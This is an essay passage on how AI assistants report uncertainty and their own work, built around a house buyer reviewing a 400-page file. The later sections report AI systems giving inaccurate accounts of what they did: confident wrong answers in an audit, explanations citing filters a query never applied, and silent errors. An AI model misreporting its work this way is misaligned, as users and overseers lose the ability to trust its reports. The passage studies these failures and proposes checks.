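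Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. The sample may be unusual, since many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

Checking more websites did not predict better answers. People who consulted other AI tools were right more often, but they were no more likely to be right on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their advantage may therefore have come from other differences between them and people who don't consult several tools.

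### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, with more caution when the stakes are high. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to express more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want and to be honest about what it did and did not do.

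Anthropic's document accepts forms of dependence that a person would endorse on reflection. It compares trust in AI with trust in a doctor or an encyclopaedia, which can be appropriate even when people can't check the information themselves, provided the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. This view is close to the track-record position. OpenAI's document warns against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, which is a different problem from accepting an unchecked analysis.

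Models don't always meet the aims stated in these documents. In the audit with buried evidence, which included models from both companies, most wrong answers came with high confidence. But the models had to give their confidence as a number, so the audit doesn't show how often they volunteer doubts in ordinary use. A more direct test would be to give assistants files with some unreadable pages and count how often their answers mention those pages.

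### Two replies to the house buyer

If the assistant tells the buyer only "No debts found", she can't know whether it read every page or what it counted as a debt. She might ask how confident it is, but she couldn't learn from an answer of "95 percent" where an error could be.

A more useful reply to the same question would be:

> I can't confirm that the property is free of debts. I read the sale contract, the register extracts and the bank's letters. The extract on page 12 lists a mortgage from 2009. The bank's letter on page 52 could mean that the owner has repaid the loan, or that the bank will cancel the mortgage once the owner repays it. I couldn't read 38 of the 400 pages, mostly scanned deeds from before 1998. A local property lawyer can check the letter and order a current register extract.

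This reply turns a general doubt into specific questions. A bilingual friend can read one sentence on page 52 in a few minutes, the buyer can ask the seller's agent for better scans, and the lawyer knows where to start.

Knowing which passage matters most can make a check much more valuable. As before, suppose the chance of error is 10 percent and a hidden debt would cost €50,000. If half of that risk comes from the bank's letter, and a translator who charges €50 to read the sentence catches nine in ten of those errors, the check saves €2,250 on average. The earlier backtranslation, done without knowing which passage mattered most, cost the same but saved only €1,000.

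After the translator's check, the remaining chance of error is about 5.5 percent. A lawyer who catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would save another €2,475 on average, so his €1,500 fee is still worth paying even though the better reply improves the cheap check.

But the buyer could mistake the detailed reply's long list of documents for proof of thorough work. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues became more confident as explanations grew longer. The reply should therefore begin with what it can't confirm. If it began with "No debts found" and left the 2009 mortgage to the end, it might reassure her more than the bare answer did.

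### When every answer carries a warning

One objection to such disclosures is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. They would have good reason to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, because it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a user has time to check 20. If all 100 carry the same warning, she has to choose at random and will find two errors on average. If only 20 carry a warning, and seven of those are wrong, she can find all seven by checking the marked answers. The other three errors will be among the 80 unmarked answers, which she may now trust too much.

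The Japanese results from Rathi and colleagues support the objection only indirectly, because they compare languages rather than people before and after months of warnings. The study by Yazan and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, because some participants never looked beyond AI. A general reminder might not change such a fixed habit, although none of them received one.

A specific disclosure should stay useful longer than a standard disclaimer because it gives facts about the buyer's own file, such as the mortgage on page 12 and the 38 unreadable pages. It could still become routine if the assistant listed three possible problems, however trivial, for every file. Developers can test this by comparing how often answers with and without a warning turn out to be wrong.

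### When the account of the work is wrong

A more serious objection is that the assistant's account of its work may be wrong. The assistant can report that it could not read a page only if it detected the problem. If it misread a scanned "7" as a "1", it would still list the page as read. Even RADAR, an agent designed to catch its own failures, made twelve silent errors for every missing result.

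The assistant's account may also not match what it did. Dutta and Moharir point out that an explanation can mention a filter that the database query never applied. They tested whether the final answer followed from the query that ran and from any plan the model had written beforehand. It did in 67 percent of cases when the plan was a short plain-language summary, and in 82 percent when the plan was a structured record of tables, filters and calculations. Although the test was small and covered only one small model, the result is a good reason not to treat a plain-language summary as evidence of what the assistant did.

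Dutta and Moharir recommend that the assistant normally write down its plan before it sees the data. Otherwise it can fill gaps in the plan afterwards and give a plausible account of a computation it never committed to. If the buyer's assistant had planned to look for a tax certificate and found none in the file, the plan would show that one was missing.

Ordinary software can record some of what the assistant did more reliably than the model can report it. A program can log which files the assistant opened and which pages yielded no text, without relying on the model's description of its own work. The log can't show whether the assistant understood a page. A quality rating from a separate program may not show this either, since such ratings gave doctors too little warning of dangerous mistranslations.

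The buyer may not be able to use a log or a database query, but the lawyer or another specialist can. To make her own decision, the buyer needs a short statement of what remains unconfirmed and who can confirm it. The lawyer needs the page numbers, the original wording of the doubtful clause and the list of unread pages.
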